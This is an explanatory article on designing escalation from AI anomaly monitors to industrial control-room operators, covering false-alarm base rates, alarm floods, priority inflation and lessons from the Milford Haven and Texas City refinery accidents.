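# Designing escalation from AI monitors to human operators without alarm floods

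## How alarms and AI monitors reach a control-room operator

In refineries, pipelines, power grids and water systems, a few operators in a control room supervise equipment they mostly cannot see. They depend on alarms, which signal an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Many plants have more alarms than their operators can use. Zhou (2021), in *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis*, attributes this to computerised control systems, which let engineers add alarms very easily, and to a lack of proper review of whether each alarm is needed. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can respond to them.

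AI monitors, a newer source of such signals, are learned or model-based programs that watch plant data and flag departures from expected behaviour. *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2025) reports that AI programs that watch for attacks on plants were still uncommon in practice in 2025. But one monitor can score hundreds of measurements every minute, so even a single installation can produce many flags.

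Someone has to decide which of those flags go to a person, who must then judge them or act on them. Passing a flagged event to a person is called escalation. Designers have to decide what an AI monitor should escalate, and when adding a monitor would leave the operator less able to oversee the plant. Both questions are easier to think about after following an ordinary alarm from the equipment to the operator's response.

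### From the sensor to the alarm list

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant fed by a tank of methanol. A pump draws methanol out, and nitrogen flows in to maintain the pressure in the tank. The simplest scenario in the experiment contains every stage of an alarm's path.

A sensor on the tank sends pressure readings to the control system. An automatic controller usually adjusts the nitrogen flow without the operator's help. The control system also compares each reading with the setpoint, a fixed limit that engineers chose in advance. In the scenario, the controller fails one minute after the start, and the pressure begins to fall. When it drops below the setpoint, the alarm becomes active and a new line appears in the alarm list on the operator's screen, typically with a sound and a colour that marks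 its priority.

The alarm line contains little information. In *Applying Alarm Management*, Alford (2019) gives the tag (the instrument's code), a description and the setpoint as examples of what an alarm carries, and warns that these may not be enough to guide a response. Here the tag is PAL01, for "pressure alarm low". The operator learns from it that the tank pressure is low, but has to work out that the automatic controller has failed.

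Some active alarms do not appear on the main list. The OPC Foundation publishes specifications that let control equipment and software exchange data, and its *4.8 Alarms* describes several ways a system can hold an alarm back. An operator can shelve an alarm, which hides it temporarily. The system can also suppress an alarm automatically, for example when it results from a more serious one. The system continues to process shelved and suppressed alarms in the background, but it does not process disabled ones. A latched alarm, by contrast, stays on after the reading returns to normal until somebody resets it, perhaps after a physical inspection. The alarms an operator sees therefore depend on decisions engineers made long before the shift, as well as on the operator's own.

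### Acknowledging an alarm and fixing its cause

The operator has four things to do with the low-pressure alarm: notice it, acknowledge it, diagnose the cause and act.

An operator acknowledges an alarm by pressing a key. The OPC Foundation's *3.1 Terms and definitions* defines "acknowledge" as confirming recognition of an alarm, and uses a separate term, "confirm", for the operator's report that someone has taken corrective action. According to Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, control systems log at least three time-stamped events for each alarm: its occurrence, its return to normal and its acknowledgement. To someone reading the log later, an alarm acknowledged within two seconds looks like a prompt response, even if nobody took corrective action.

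Diagnosis is usually the hard part. Low pressure in the tank could come from a failed controller, an interrupted nitrogen supply, a leak or a bad sensor, and each needs a different response. Fung and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about protecting industrial control systems and found that they often struggled with tasks that come after detection, such as diagnosis. At one particle accelerator, according to the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), control-room operators pass some alarms to technicians when an alarm's frequency, timing or context points to a deeper equipment problem.

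The operator in the simulated plant then has to switch the nitrogen valve from automatic to manual and set the flow within the range given in the procedure. Amazu and colleagues measured reaction time up to the switch to manual, response time up to the last valve adjustment, and recovery time up to when the alarm cleared. If the operator is too slow, air gets into the tank, then the plant shuts down, and in the worst case the tank implodes. Most alarms similarly give the operator a limited time to act before the first serious consequence, and reading other alarms uses up some of that time.

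The same experiment gives a reason to distrust acknowledgements as a measure of performance. Its 92 participants worked in four groups with different kinds of support, and one of the three scenarios included an alarm flood. During the flood, participants whose system filtered out non-critical alarms acknowledged more alarms than those without the filter, and fewer of these participants ended in error. Adding an AI adviser to a system that already had the filter and on-screen procedures also increased acknowledgements during the flood, but nothing else changed significantly. In the simple tank scenario, participants with the adviser acknowledged fewer alarms and restored the pressure faster.

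More acknowledgements went with better results in one comparison and unchanged results in another, while in a third, fewer acknowledgements went with better results. Amazu and colleagues suggest that acknowledging many alarms can be a sign of poor perception of the critical one. That may be true of some people, but the study's comparisons look too mixed to support it as a rule. Most of the participants were master's students in chemical engineering, so the size of these effects might well differ among experienced operators. Still, judging an escalation design by how quickly people acknowledge alarms would be unwise.

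### How an AI monitor differs from a fixed limit

A fixed-limit alarm compares one reading with a set limit. An engineer chooses that limit because readings beyond it indicate trouble, so the engineer can write down in advance what the operator should do. However, the alarm does not go off until the reading crosses the limit, even if the rest of the plant is behaving abnormally.

An AI monitor starts from a record of the plant in normal operation. Engineers seldom have enough recorded attacks or faults to train a program on labelled examples, so they train it on normality and look for departures. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, describe the common method ("ICS" stands for industrial control systems). At each moment *t* the program does the following:

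1. It takes the readings of all sensors and the commands to all actuators (valves, pumps and the like) over the previous *h* time steps.
2. From these it predicts the state of the whole plant at time *t*.
3. It compares the prediction with the actual state and adds up the differences into a single error.
4. If the error exceeds a threshold, it flags an anomaly.

A similar method reconstructs readings instead of predicting them. The program compresses the current readings into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to rebuild the originals. Because it was trained only on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, and the size of the mismatch again serves as the error. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) traces a statistical version, which projects correlated readings onto a few underlying dimensions, to methods that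 process engineers had established by the early 1990s.

Engineers set the threshold using the program's errors on normal data. If they set it so that 1% of normal moments exceed it, the false-positive rate is 1%. Exceeding the threshold indicates that similar readings were rare or absent in the training record, but not whether they are dangerous.

On the methanol tank, this could give the operator several more minutes to respond. During normal running, the pressure holds steady while the pump works and nitrogen flows in. When the controller fails, the actual pressure starts to drift from the predicted pressure, possibly well before it reaches the low limit. But the prediction error would also grow after unusual but harmless events, such as the crew running the pump at a speed they had never used before or a technician recalibrating the sensor. The program can also miss a real fault, such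 as a valve that was leaking throughout the training period, because it treats the leak as normal.

The faults a detector misses depend on the quantity it scores. Blakely tested 11 detectors on simulated disturbances, including one that scored how fast each reading was changing. Shifting a sensor by a constant amount does not change the differences between consecutive readings, and on data from a real test plant this detector did no better than chance at finding such shifts. It did worse than chance on sensors frozen at a fixed value, because healthy readings always carry some noise and so change more than frozen ones. Detectors that compared levels found the frozen sensors easily. A plant that relies on one kind of detector will therefore have blind spots that adjusting the threshold cannot remove.

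Fung and colleagues point out that most proposed monitors of this type only classify the plant as a whole as normal or anomalous. Attribution methods rank sensors and actuators by how much each contributed to an anomaly flag. When Fung and colleagues tested these methods on attacks that manipulated particular components, the top-ranked component was the right one in fewer than 39% of cases. A flag like this helps the operator notice a problem, the first of the four tasks, but the operator still has to do most of the diagnosis and choose the remedy.

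It is doubtful that an AI flag meaning only "something is unusual" counts as an alarm, because it comes with no defined response for the operator. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation (ISA) standard that many process plants follow, defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of an equipment or process problem that needs a timely response. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reproduces the definition. exida's *Alarm Management* explains that the operator must have a defined response, and that information for an engineer or maintenance technician is not an alarm, nor is a normal event such as a pump stopping. ISA-18.2 used the word "alert" for notifications that don't meet the definition, as Stauffer explains in *When is an alarm not an alarm*, and a separate ISA technical report now covers them. Whether a given AI flag belongs on the alarm list is decided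 in alarm rationalization, the review that settles which alarms should exist and at what setting and priority.

### False alarms and the base rate

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the condition it reports is absent. A miss is a real abnormal condition for which no alarm comes. Lowering a detector's threshold trades misses for false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Neither rate, however, answers the question an operator has when a new line appears on the screen, which is how likely this one is to be real. The answer is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are true:

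precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the condition occurs. Suppose a detector scores the plant once a minute, has a 1% false-positive rate, and catches 95% of faults. Suppose also that a fault occurs once in 30 days and, for simplicity, produces at most one alarm.

Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, nearly all of them normal. The detector raises a false alarm in 1% of these normal minutes, or about 432 times a month and 14 times a day. It also raises an average of 0.95 true alarms a month, so its precision is 0.95 ÷ 432.95, or about 0.2%. An operator who investigates every alarm will find roughly one real fault in every 456 investigations.

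A detector that is "95% accurate on faults and 99% accurate on normal data" has a lower precision than most people expect. Normal minutes outnumber faults by more than 40,000 to one, so even a 1% error rate on normal data produces far more false alarms than true ones. Improving the detection of faults barely helps, since a detector that caught every fault would still have a precision of 0.2%. Only a much lower false-positive rate raises precision substantially, as the following figures show. They hold detection at 95%, which is generous, since a stricter threshold normally misses more faults.

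| False-positive rate per minute | False alarms a day, one detector | Precision | False alarms a day, fifty detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 0.2% | 720 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 2% | 72 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 18% | 7 |
| 0.001% | 0.014 | 69% | 0.7 |

The last column matters because a plant may well have separate detectors for its pumps, tanks, compressors and other equipment. Fifty detectors with a false-positive rate of 1% give about five false alarms every ten minutes, or 30 an hour. According to ISA Interchange, the society's blog, any higher rate is very likely to be too demanding.

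The number of false alarms depends as much on how often a detector makes a decision as on its false-positive rate, so the rate alone is a poor guide to an operator's workload. At Blakely's rate of one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% produces about 29. Some detectors score a whole window of readings at once. One neural network in Blakely's comparison gave about one score for every 20 from a detector that judged each sample, so it would interrupt the operator far less often at the same nominal false-positive rate.

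Counting by the minute can also mislead. If the monthly fault lasts an hour and the detector flags 95% of those 60 minutes, there are 57 true flags and about 431 false ones, so precision rises to nearly 12%. This hardly helps the operator, because all 57 flags concern the same fault. False flags also often come in runs, and a system that merges each run into one alarm will interrupt the operator less than the per-minute count suggests. It seems best to ask for both figures per event, with a stated rule for when one event ends and the next begins.

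A detector with low precision can still be worth using, depending on how long each check takes and how serious a missed fault would be, both of which vary from plant to plant. If an operator can check each flag in ten seconds by glancing at a trend chart, and the monthly fault could destroy a tank, then 14 false alarms a day may be acceptable. At five minutes per check, those alarms would take about 70 minutes a day. Fifty such detectors would need about 60 hours of checking every day, more than any control room can spare. In a small survey by Fung and colleagues, three of seven practitioners complained of excessive false positives that set off "wild goose chases".

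### Nuisance alarms and alarm floods

Engineers use the term nuisance alarm for one that sounds too often, stays on too long or calls for no action, whether or not the condition it reports is real. *Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, distinguishes chattering alarms, which repeat rapidly, from fleeting alarms, which appear and clear within a very short time. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* counts any alarm that has been active for more than 24 hours as stale. Duplicate alarms report the same condition more than once, for example when two sensors on one tank both register low pressure.

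Alarms usually chatter because a reading hovers around its setpoint and keeps crossing it. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes the standard fixes in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). With a deadband, the alarm clears only after the reading has moved some distance back past the setpoint. With a delay, the alarm sounds only after the reading has stayed beyond the setpoint for a set time, or clears only after the reading has stayed back within it for a set time.

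AI monitors can produce all of these nuisance alarms. A monitor's error score fluctuates and is compared with a threshold, so its alarm can chatter. A monitor trained before the plant replaced a pump may flag the new pump continuously, producing a stale alarm until someone retrains the monitor. Monitors that share a sensor will flag the same disturbance together. Deadbands and delays work on an error score much as they do on a pressure reading, but a delay reduces the early warning that made the monitor attractive.

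An alarm flood is a period in which more alarms arrive than the operator can respond to. The usual marker is 10 alarms in 10 minutes because that is about the most a person can analyse and react to, according to an industry consortium's guidance cited by CSB. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* describes operators in a flood as no longer able to tell important alarms from duplicate or irrelevant ones.

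The fifty detectors from the worked example use half of this capacity on an ordinary day. If their false alarms occur randomly and independently, the count will exceed ten in a little over 1% of ten-minute periods, or about twice a day. In practice, the false alarms would probably cluster because detectors share sensors and react to the same harmless changes, which would make the floods worse.

Even perfect detectors would not prevent alarm floods, because real disturbances spread. When a reactor shuts down, pressures, temperatures, flows and levels all over the plant leave their usual ranges within minutes, and the resulting alarms are all correct. If one failure disturbed fifty pieces of equipment, each with its own perfect detector, the detectors would raise fifty true alarms.

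Langstrand, McDonald and Nguyen (2020) write in *Report for 2.2.1 Task 5* that a nuclear plant shutdown might present operators in an older control room with 20 to 30 alarms, while an upgraded digital control room shows 150 to 200 alarm points on a single screen. In one of their simulations, the start of emergency cooling and a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown) with no underlying cause put 105 alarms on the screen. A simulated leak in the reactor's cooling circuit, which also led to a trip, again produced 105 alarms. Operators could not have told the two situations apart by the number of alarms, and better sensors or sharper thresholds would not have shortened either list.

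Langstrand and colleagues trained a model to predict which alarms normally accompany a given plant state, so that the display could separate those from the rest. For the leak, the model marked 36 of the 105 alarms as unexpected. Seven of these were among the first 50 to arrive, and those seven pointed to the cause of the shutdown. They expected the shorter list to make the crew's diagnosis easier, which is plausible, although 36 alarms are still a lot to read during an emergency. During a routine cooldown, the model also wrongly marked six alarms as unexpected that were normal for that stage.

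## Milford Haven, 1994: 275 alarms in under eleven minutes

On Sunday 24 July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, caused minor injuries to 26 people. It could have been much worse on a working day, with more staff on site. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997. The accident is a hard test for any scheme that reduces the number of alarms, because the control system displayed the underlying fault incorrectly.

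### A shut valve that the screen showed as open

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the investigation, begins with a severe electrical storm that upset several units that morning. Lightning started a fire on the crude distillation unit, which supplied the units downstream. Staff shut down that unit and, over the morning, all the others except the fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. The explosion came about five hours after the storm began to disrupt the plant.

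Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, names the equipment involved, which makes it possible to follow the liquid through the cracker:

1. The valve that let liquid out of the debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from petrol, failed shut. The control system showed it as open.
2. Pumps kept pushing liquid into the column. Once the column was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare line.
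3. The liquid collected in the flare knockout drum, a vessel that catches liquid so that only gas goes on to burn at the flare. The drum once had an automatic pump that emptied it quickly. Years earlier, the refinery had replaced this with a much slower recycling arrangement, to cut losses and reprocessing costs, without assessing what could go wrong.
4. The drum overfilled, and liquid entered an outlet pipe that was corroded and not strong enough for a mixture of liquid and gas. The pipe broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited 110 metres away.

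The explosion disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn, and they lasted until Tuesday evening. The refinery stayed shut for nine weeks and needed another nine to regain full capacity. Marsh puts the cost at $154 million.

For several hours the operators could have prevented the explosion by realising that the column was filling and stopping the feed, although better alarms would not have freed the valve or replaced the corroded pipe. They were instead trying to keep the cracker running, and Marsh mentions attempts to restart one of its compressors shortly before the pipe broke.

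### One alarm every two to three seconds

HSE's full report says alarms came every two to three seconds before the explosion, with 275 in the last 10.7 minutes. This is about 26 a minute, or 26 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies* reports that two operators were on duty to deal with them.

The figure of 275 comes from one surviving journal, a log of control system events. Newer entries had overwritten four of the 16 relevant journals before investigators could use them, so the true number may be higher. The figure also covers only the end of the accident. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage lasting five hours, but the rate may have varied over that time.

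In a simulated distillation column used by Adhitya and colleagues, one fault can set off many alarms. In one scenario, the pump that returns condensed liquid to the top of the column gradually loses power. With less cool liquid coming down, the temperature at the top rises and sets off an alarm. Liquid backs up in the pump's drum and sets off a second. The warming then spreads down the column and sets off four more temperature alarms. Less vapour condenses, so the liquid level at the bottom falls too low and sets off a seventh alarm. The eighth comes when the pressure climbs too high. All eight alarms are true and result from the pump's loss of power, but none is for the pump itself.

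Working back from such alarms to the cause takes time. Adhitya and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to diagnose faults in this column from a list of six, plus "none of the above". Without aid, they took 144 seconds on average. At the Milford Haven rate, about 60 more alarms would have arrived in that time. Experienced operators would no doubt be faster than students, but they would also have a whole refinery unit to consider and no list of possible answers.

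An operator who acknowledges each alarm as it arrives, at 26 a minute, has no time left for diagnosis. Ignoring the alarms frees up time to think, but the operator is then likely to miss a new and important one. In practice, operators seem to choose to ignore them. *Alarm handling*, a briefing note from the oil and gas industry group HPOG, reports that operators in an emergency may abandon the alarm list at as few as 10 alarms a minute, well under half the Milford Haven rate.

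### High priority for 87% of alarms

Alarm priorities are meant to let an operator read the few most important alarms during an alarm flood and leave the rest. HSE found that the refinery had about 2,040 configured alarms, 87% of them high priority. The site had no rule for deciding which alarms should be high priority.

These priorities were of little use. If the alarms that sounded had the same mix of priorities as the whole set, about 239 of the 275 were high priority, and an operator who ignored the rest would still have faced a new alarm every 2.7 seconds. If only 5% had been high priority, there would have been about 14 high-priority alarms in the same period. That is still slightly above the flood marker, but two people could have read them.

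Priority inflation of this kind probably arises because engineers set priorities one alarm at a time. Almost any alarm at a refinery can be linked to some serious outcome, and an engineer who marks it as high priority doesn't see the harm, which falls on the operator when hundreds sound together. In a 2016 student dissertation, Hills found the same problem in other industrial alarm data, with high priority assigned at an average of five to six times the standard's level. Alarm rationalization is meant to prevent priority inflation.

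The decisive alarm at Milford Haven was for high level in the flare drum. It came about 25 minutes before the explosion, and HSE found no evidence that anyone saw it. If alarms kept arriving every two to three seconds, between 500 and 750 followed it. The scrolling alarm list made matters worse. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* points out that such a list makes the newest alarms easy to see, but earlier ones may scroll off the screen, and nothing in the list shows where in the plant each event is happening. Twenty-five minutes would probably have been enough time to cut the feed to the column if the operators had noticed the alarm and understood that liquid in the flare drum meant an overfull vessel upstream.

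AI monitors could easily bring back priority inflation. An alarm's priority should reflect how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would come, and an error score measures neither. During the storm, a shut-down unit would have produced very high error scores while posing little danger. The rising level in the flare drum would have changed a plant-wide score only slightly, so a monitor that ranked its flags by score would have put the drum near the bottom.

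### No display of the whole unit

The operators might have found the blocked column without an alarm by noticing that more liquid was going into it than coming out. HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. The operators could view parts of the cracker, but no screen showed the flows in and out together. Marsh's first lesson from the accident is that the graphics should include an overview with mass and heat balances.

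A mass balance is simple bookkeeping:

change in contents = inflow − outflow

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 tonnes of liquid enter a column every hour and 60 leave, so the contents stay constant. If the outlet valve shuts, the column gains a tonne every minute, whatever the screen shows for the valve. An operator can spot this quickly if inflow, outflow and level are displayed together, but may never compare the three numbers if they have to be collected from separate screens during a storm.

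A test with 21 operators at a North American ethylene plant suggests that overview displays help. A display consultant describes it in Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006). Ten operators used traditional displays that filled each screen with a single window, and eleven used displays that combined several levels of detail with continuous trend charts. Those with the newer displays noticed the simulated problem before the first alarm 48% of the time, against 10% for the others, and dealt with it successfully 96% of the time, against 70%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because each group came from a different unit and used the displays it already knew, and because the newer displays differed from the traditional ones in many ways. Still, differences between the groups probably don't explain the whole gap of 38 percentage points in noticing the problem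 before any alarm, and the Milford Haven operators lacked that ability most.

### Whether grouping the alarms by cause would have helped

Modern software can reduce such a flood by grouping alarms that share a cause. It learns from past records which alarms tend to precede others, and builds a graph with arrows from earlier alarms to later ones. During a flood, it finds the active alarms in the graph and picks out those with no active alarm upstream of them. *EvoCause* (2026) describes this approach for telecommunication networks, with a language model proposing corrections to the graph. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites an analysis in which two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day flood.

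At Milford Haven, grouping would probably have separated alarms for the units already shut down from alarms for the running cracker, which alone would have been a real help. But a grouping program learns from past events, and the refinery's records probably included no other morning when lightning had stopped every unit but one.

Grouping could also have hidden the most important alarm. The flare drum filled because of trouble upstream, so a program that shows only the first alarm in each chain would have treated the drum's alarm as a symptom and hidden it. In the simulated plant in *LMT* (2026), a method for learning such graphs from the text of alarm records, trouble in the feed, reactor, catalyst or column can likewise lead to alarms in the recovery and safety systems at the end of the chain. Those last alarms are little help in finding the cause, but they show how close the plant is to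 an accident. A grouped display therefore needs to show the most dangerous consequence in each group as well as the likely cause.

The false valve reading is a more basic obstacle. The valve appeared to be open, as it should have been, so it triggered no alarm. A program that looks for the cause among the alarms that sounded would have missed it. At best, the program could have identified the earliest effect, perhaps a high level in the debutaniser.

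One experiment comes close to testing this directly. In Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021), 11 working operators handled a simulated compressor failure at an ethylene plant while one valve, shown as closed on their screens, was open. Each operator handled the failure both with about 250 alarms and with about five, after the system removed those the failure made predictable. They also worked with and without a program that did most of the routine shutdown steps and cut the operators' own control actions from about 120 to eight.

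With five alarms instead of 250, the operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. The researchers measured the gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the total is a rough measure of how long the search took. By that measure, having fewer alarms did not help operators find a valve whose display was false. Automating the routine steps reduced both the workload and the gas burned.

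This result needs some caution because the journal abstract, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (2022), covers six scenarios instead of four and reports that alarm management significantly affected both workload and performance. Its statistical test combined the two outcomes, so a large effect on workload might account for much of that finding, but alarm management may also have improved performance by too little to detect with 11 operators. The operators also knew beforehand that a valve would fail. Nobody at Milford Haven had that hint, so a shorter alarm list alone is even less likely to have led them to the valve.

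A monitor that checked the readings against each other would have had a better chance. Plants rarely measure the actual position of a control valve, according to *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment* (2026), so software usually has to infer it from other readings. One way is to use the mass balance. If the program calculates the outflow from the displayed valve position, it expects a steady level, and the difference between the expected and measured levels grows every minute. *From Detection to Action* (2026) monitors such differences, among other quantities, in a simulated reactor where one possible fault is a cooling valve stuck closed. The check needs a working level gauge and would have to run early, because a gauge can't show any further rise once the liquid is above its range.

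Even then, the program could detect only that the readings disagree, not whether the valve is shut or the level gauge is wrong. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested how well software can tell a real process change from a faulty instrument or corrupted data, using simulated readings from one sensor at a time. Conventional detectors identified the right cause in 90% of 260 incidents, but in only 80% of the 100 where an instrument was at fault. Four language models given the same evidence were right in 47% to 59% of incidents. When the models only had to explain the detectors' conclusion, every explanation that passed the system's checks gave the same cause as the detectors, including in the 26 incidents where the detectors were wrong.

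An operator in an alarm flood has little time to question a fluent explanation, and "faulty level gauge" would have been a disastrous one at Milford Haven. It would be safer to escalate the fact that the debutaniser's gauge shows a rising level although its outlet valve shows open. That conflict exists whichever instrument is wrong, and the operator can act on it by sending someone to look at the valve and cutting the feed until the fault is found.

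## Texas City, 2005: one alarm treated as normal, another that never sounded

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed during a startup. The explosions and fires that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. The failure was different from the one at Milford Haven, though people who write about alarm floods often cite the two together. The key findings in the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) do not mention an excess of alarms. One high-level alarm stayed on for about ten hours, and the crew took it for an ordinary part of a startup. A second, independent alarm was broken and never sounded. An AI monitor could fail in either way, by learning to treat a dangerous condition as normal or by breaking without anyone noticing.

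### A gauge reading of 7.9 feet with the liquid at 158 feet

The tower separated a liquid hydrocarbon mixture into lighter and heavier parts. It was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The first high-level alarm came on at a gauge reading of 72%, or 7.6 feet. A switch unconnected to the gauge should have triggered the second alarm at 7.9 feet, or a reading of about 78%.

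The night crew began filling the tower after a month of maintenance. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., and one of the crew acknowledged it. They kept filling until the gauge read 99%, when the true level was about 13 feet. They then stopped and left the outlet valve closed for the next shift. Nobody noticed that the second alarm had not sounded.

The day shift resumed filling at 9:51. The control-room operator thought the heavy product should not go to storage, apparently because of a misunderstanding about which tanks were full, and kept the outlet valve closed. The gauge reading fell over the next three hours, even though liquid was flowing in and little or none was flowing out.

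| Time | Gauge reading | Level according to the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge worked by measuring how much the liquid buoyed up a submerged body. Once liquid covers the body completely, a higher level adds no more buoyancy, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. The crew was heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so the reading dropped. The gauge was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but the hot liquid at the bottom of the tower was only 0.55 times as dense. CSB calculated that a fully submerged gauge would read 78% at that density, which matched the actual reading. Nobody had updated the gauge's data sheet since 1975, when the tower served a different process.

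The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked right. The operator was concerned about rising pressure and the lack of outflow, and began to open the outlet valve shortly after 12:42 p.m. Hot liquid started to leave at 12:59 and warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger. The tower's contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. Relief valves sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

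### Silence as confirmation

According to CSB, the operator took the silence of the second alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. A backup alarm's silence is good evidence of that only if the alarm would have sounded had the level stayed high. Staff had reported this one as faulty several times in two years, and maintenance workers said that work orders were closed even though nobody had completed the repairs. The day before the accident, a supervisor told technicians who were checking the critical alarms that there was no time for more checks, then initialled the startup procedure as if they had finished.

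The fault was detectable from the plant's own data at about 3 a.m., when the gauge read 99% and a second alarm, set at about 78%, should have been on. The alarm stayed silent even though the gauge remained above that setting until about 1 p.m. A program comparing the two could have reported the conflict more than six hours before the day shift resumed filling. The crew could hardly have spotted it, because the second alarm's setting was not in the procedure, the control data or the training materials. An operator told of the conflict could have acted on it without knowing which instrument was wrong, as with the valve at Milford Haven.

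### 65 high-level alarms in 19 startups

The written procedure called for a gauge reading of 50%, but the night crew ignored it, as crews usually did. The CSB examined computer records of 19 startups between April 2000 and March 2005, including the one that ended in the explosion. The level exceeded the high-level alarm limit 65 times, for more than 50 hours in all. In 15 startups it rose above the gauge's range, and in eight of those it stayed there for more than an hour. Only one startup kept the level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limits.

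The crews filled the tower high to reduce the risk of the level falling too far, since it swung widely during startups. If it fell too far, the furnace that heated the tower could lose its flow and shut down or suffer damage. The low-level alarm came on only nine times, for a little over five hours. Operators knew the consequences of a low level well, but neither their training nor BP's operating limits explained the danger of a high one. Another tower in the same unit had overfilled in 1994 and released a large amount of vapour, but the unit's 1998 hazard review did not address it.

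Every startup that ended without visible harm gave the crew another reason to carry on through the alarm. A little arithmetic shows how weak a warning it had become. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by

P(alarm, given danger) ÷ P(alarm, given an ordinary startup)

The level went above the gauge's range in 15 of the 19 startups, so the alarm must have come on in at least 14 of the 18 that did not end in disaster. Even if the alarm always came on before a disaster, it would be at most 1 ÷ (14/18), or about 1.3, times as likely to come on in a startup that ended in disaster as in one that did not. A crew that put the risk at one in a thousand could have justified raising it to about 1.3 in a thousand. The alarm was true every time, but its limit did not separate a dangerous startup from the others, so a more accurate sensor would not have made it a better warning.

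Once on, the alarm also could not signal that the liquid was still rising. It stayed on the list, already acknowledged, while the level rose another 150 feet. Emerson counts an alarm as stale only after 24 hours, so its count would have missed this one.

By then the problem was one for engineers, because an alarm that is on for 50 hours during startups needs a different limit, procedure or piece of equipment, and nobody in a control room can supply those in the middle of a shift. BP had a program for recording departures from operating limits, but it contained no upper limit for the tower's level, and nobody had activated its reports to managers. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes an industry standard for process safety indicators, published in 2010 after CSB recommended one. The time each alarm is on during startups would be an easy indicator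 for a plant to track internally.

### What a monitor would learn from these startups

CSB's data give good reason to worry about what an AI monitor trained on BP's 18 earlier startups would have done on 23 March, though this is an inference rather than a test result.

A typical monitor predicts the plant's state from recent readings and flags large prediction errors. In these records, a gauge near 100%, an outlet valve under manual control and a pressure above its alarm limit were all common, so none of them would have added much to the error. The temperature of the liquid returning from the furnace rose by 73°F an hour that day, which exceeded the procedure's limit of 50°F an hour but was slower than in most of the 19 startups, when it had risen by more than 100°F an hour.

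The long period with the outlet closed was more unusual. Whether the monitor would have flagged it depends largely on how many minutes or hours of data it analyzed at once. Ten minutes of data would have shown a steady feed, a closed valve and a slowly falling gauge, which probably resembled parts of earlier startups. A monitor that analyzed several hours at once would have had a better chance, but 18 examples are very few for learning how a whole startup should go.

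If engineers left startups out of the training data, the monitor would flag every startup, and the crew would probably learn to ignore it, as they had learned to ignore the level alarm. Engineers could instead keep only the startups that stayed within limits, but only one at Texas City would have qualified.

The limits also have to be right. BP's documents gave the tower's pressure limit as 70 psi (pounds per square inch), although the company had lowered the tower's rating to 40 psi in 2003. They gave no upper limit for the liquid level. A filter based on those documents would have accepted most of the unsafe startups as normal. Someone who understands the process has to decide which periods were safe, because the absence of an accident is poor evidence of safety.

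### Adding up the flows

A program checking the mass balance would have needed only the flow into the unit, the flow out and the size of the tower, and would not have depended on this history. CSB found that the control system did no such calculation and showed the two flows on separate screens.

The feed was about 20,000 barrels a day, or 583 US gallons a minute. The tower held about 154,800 gallons over its 170 feet, or 911 gallons per foot. With the outlet closed, the level would rise by

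583 ÷ 911 ≈ 0.64 feet a minute, or about 38 feet an hour

Starting from 13 feet at 9:51, this estimate gives 67 feet at 11:16, the same as CSB's figure. At 12:42 it gives 122 feet, against CSB's 140, probably because it leaves out the expansion of the heated liquid. It also ignores liquid held in pipes and other equipment. These errors hardly matter, because the estimate passes 30 feet within half an hour while the gauge shows less than nine.

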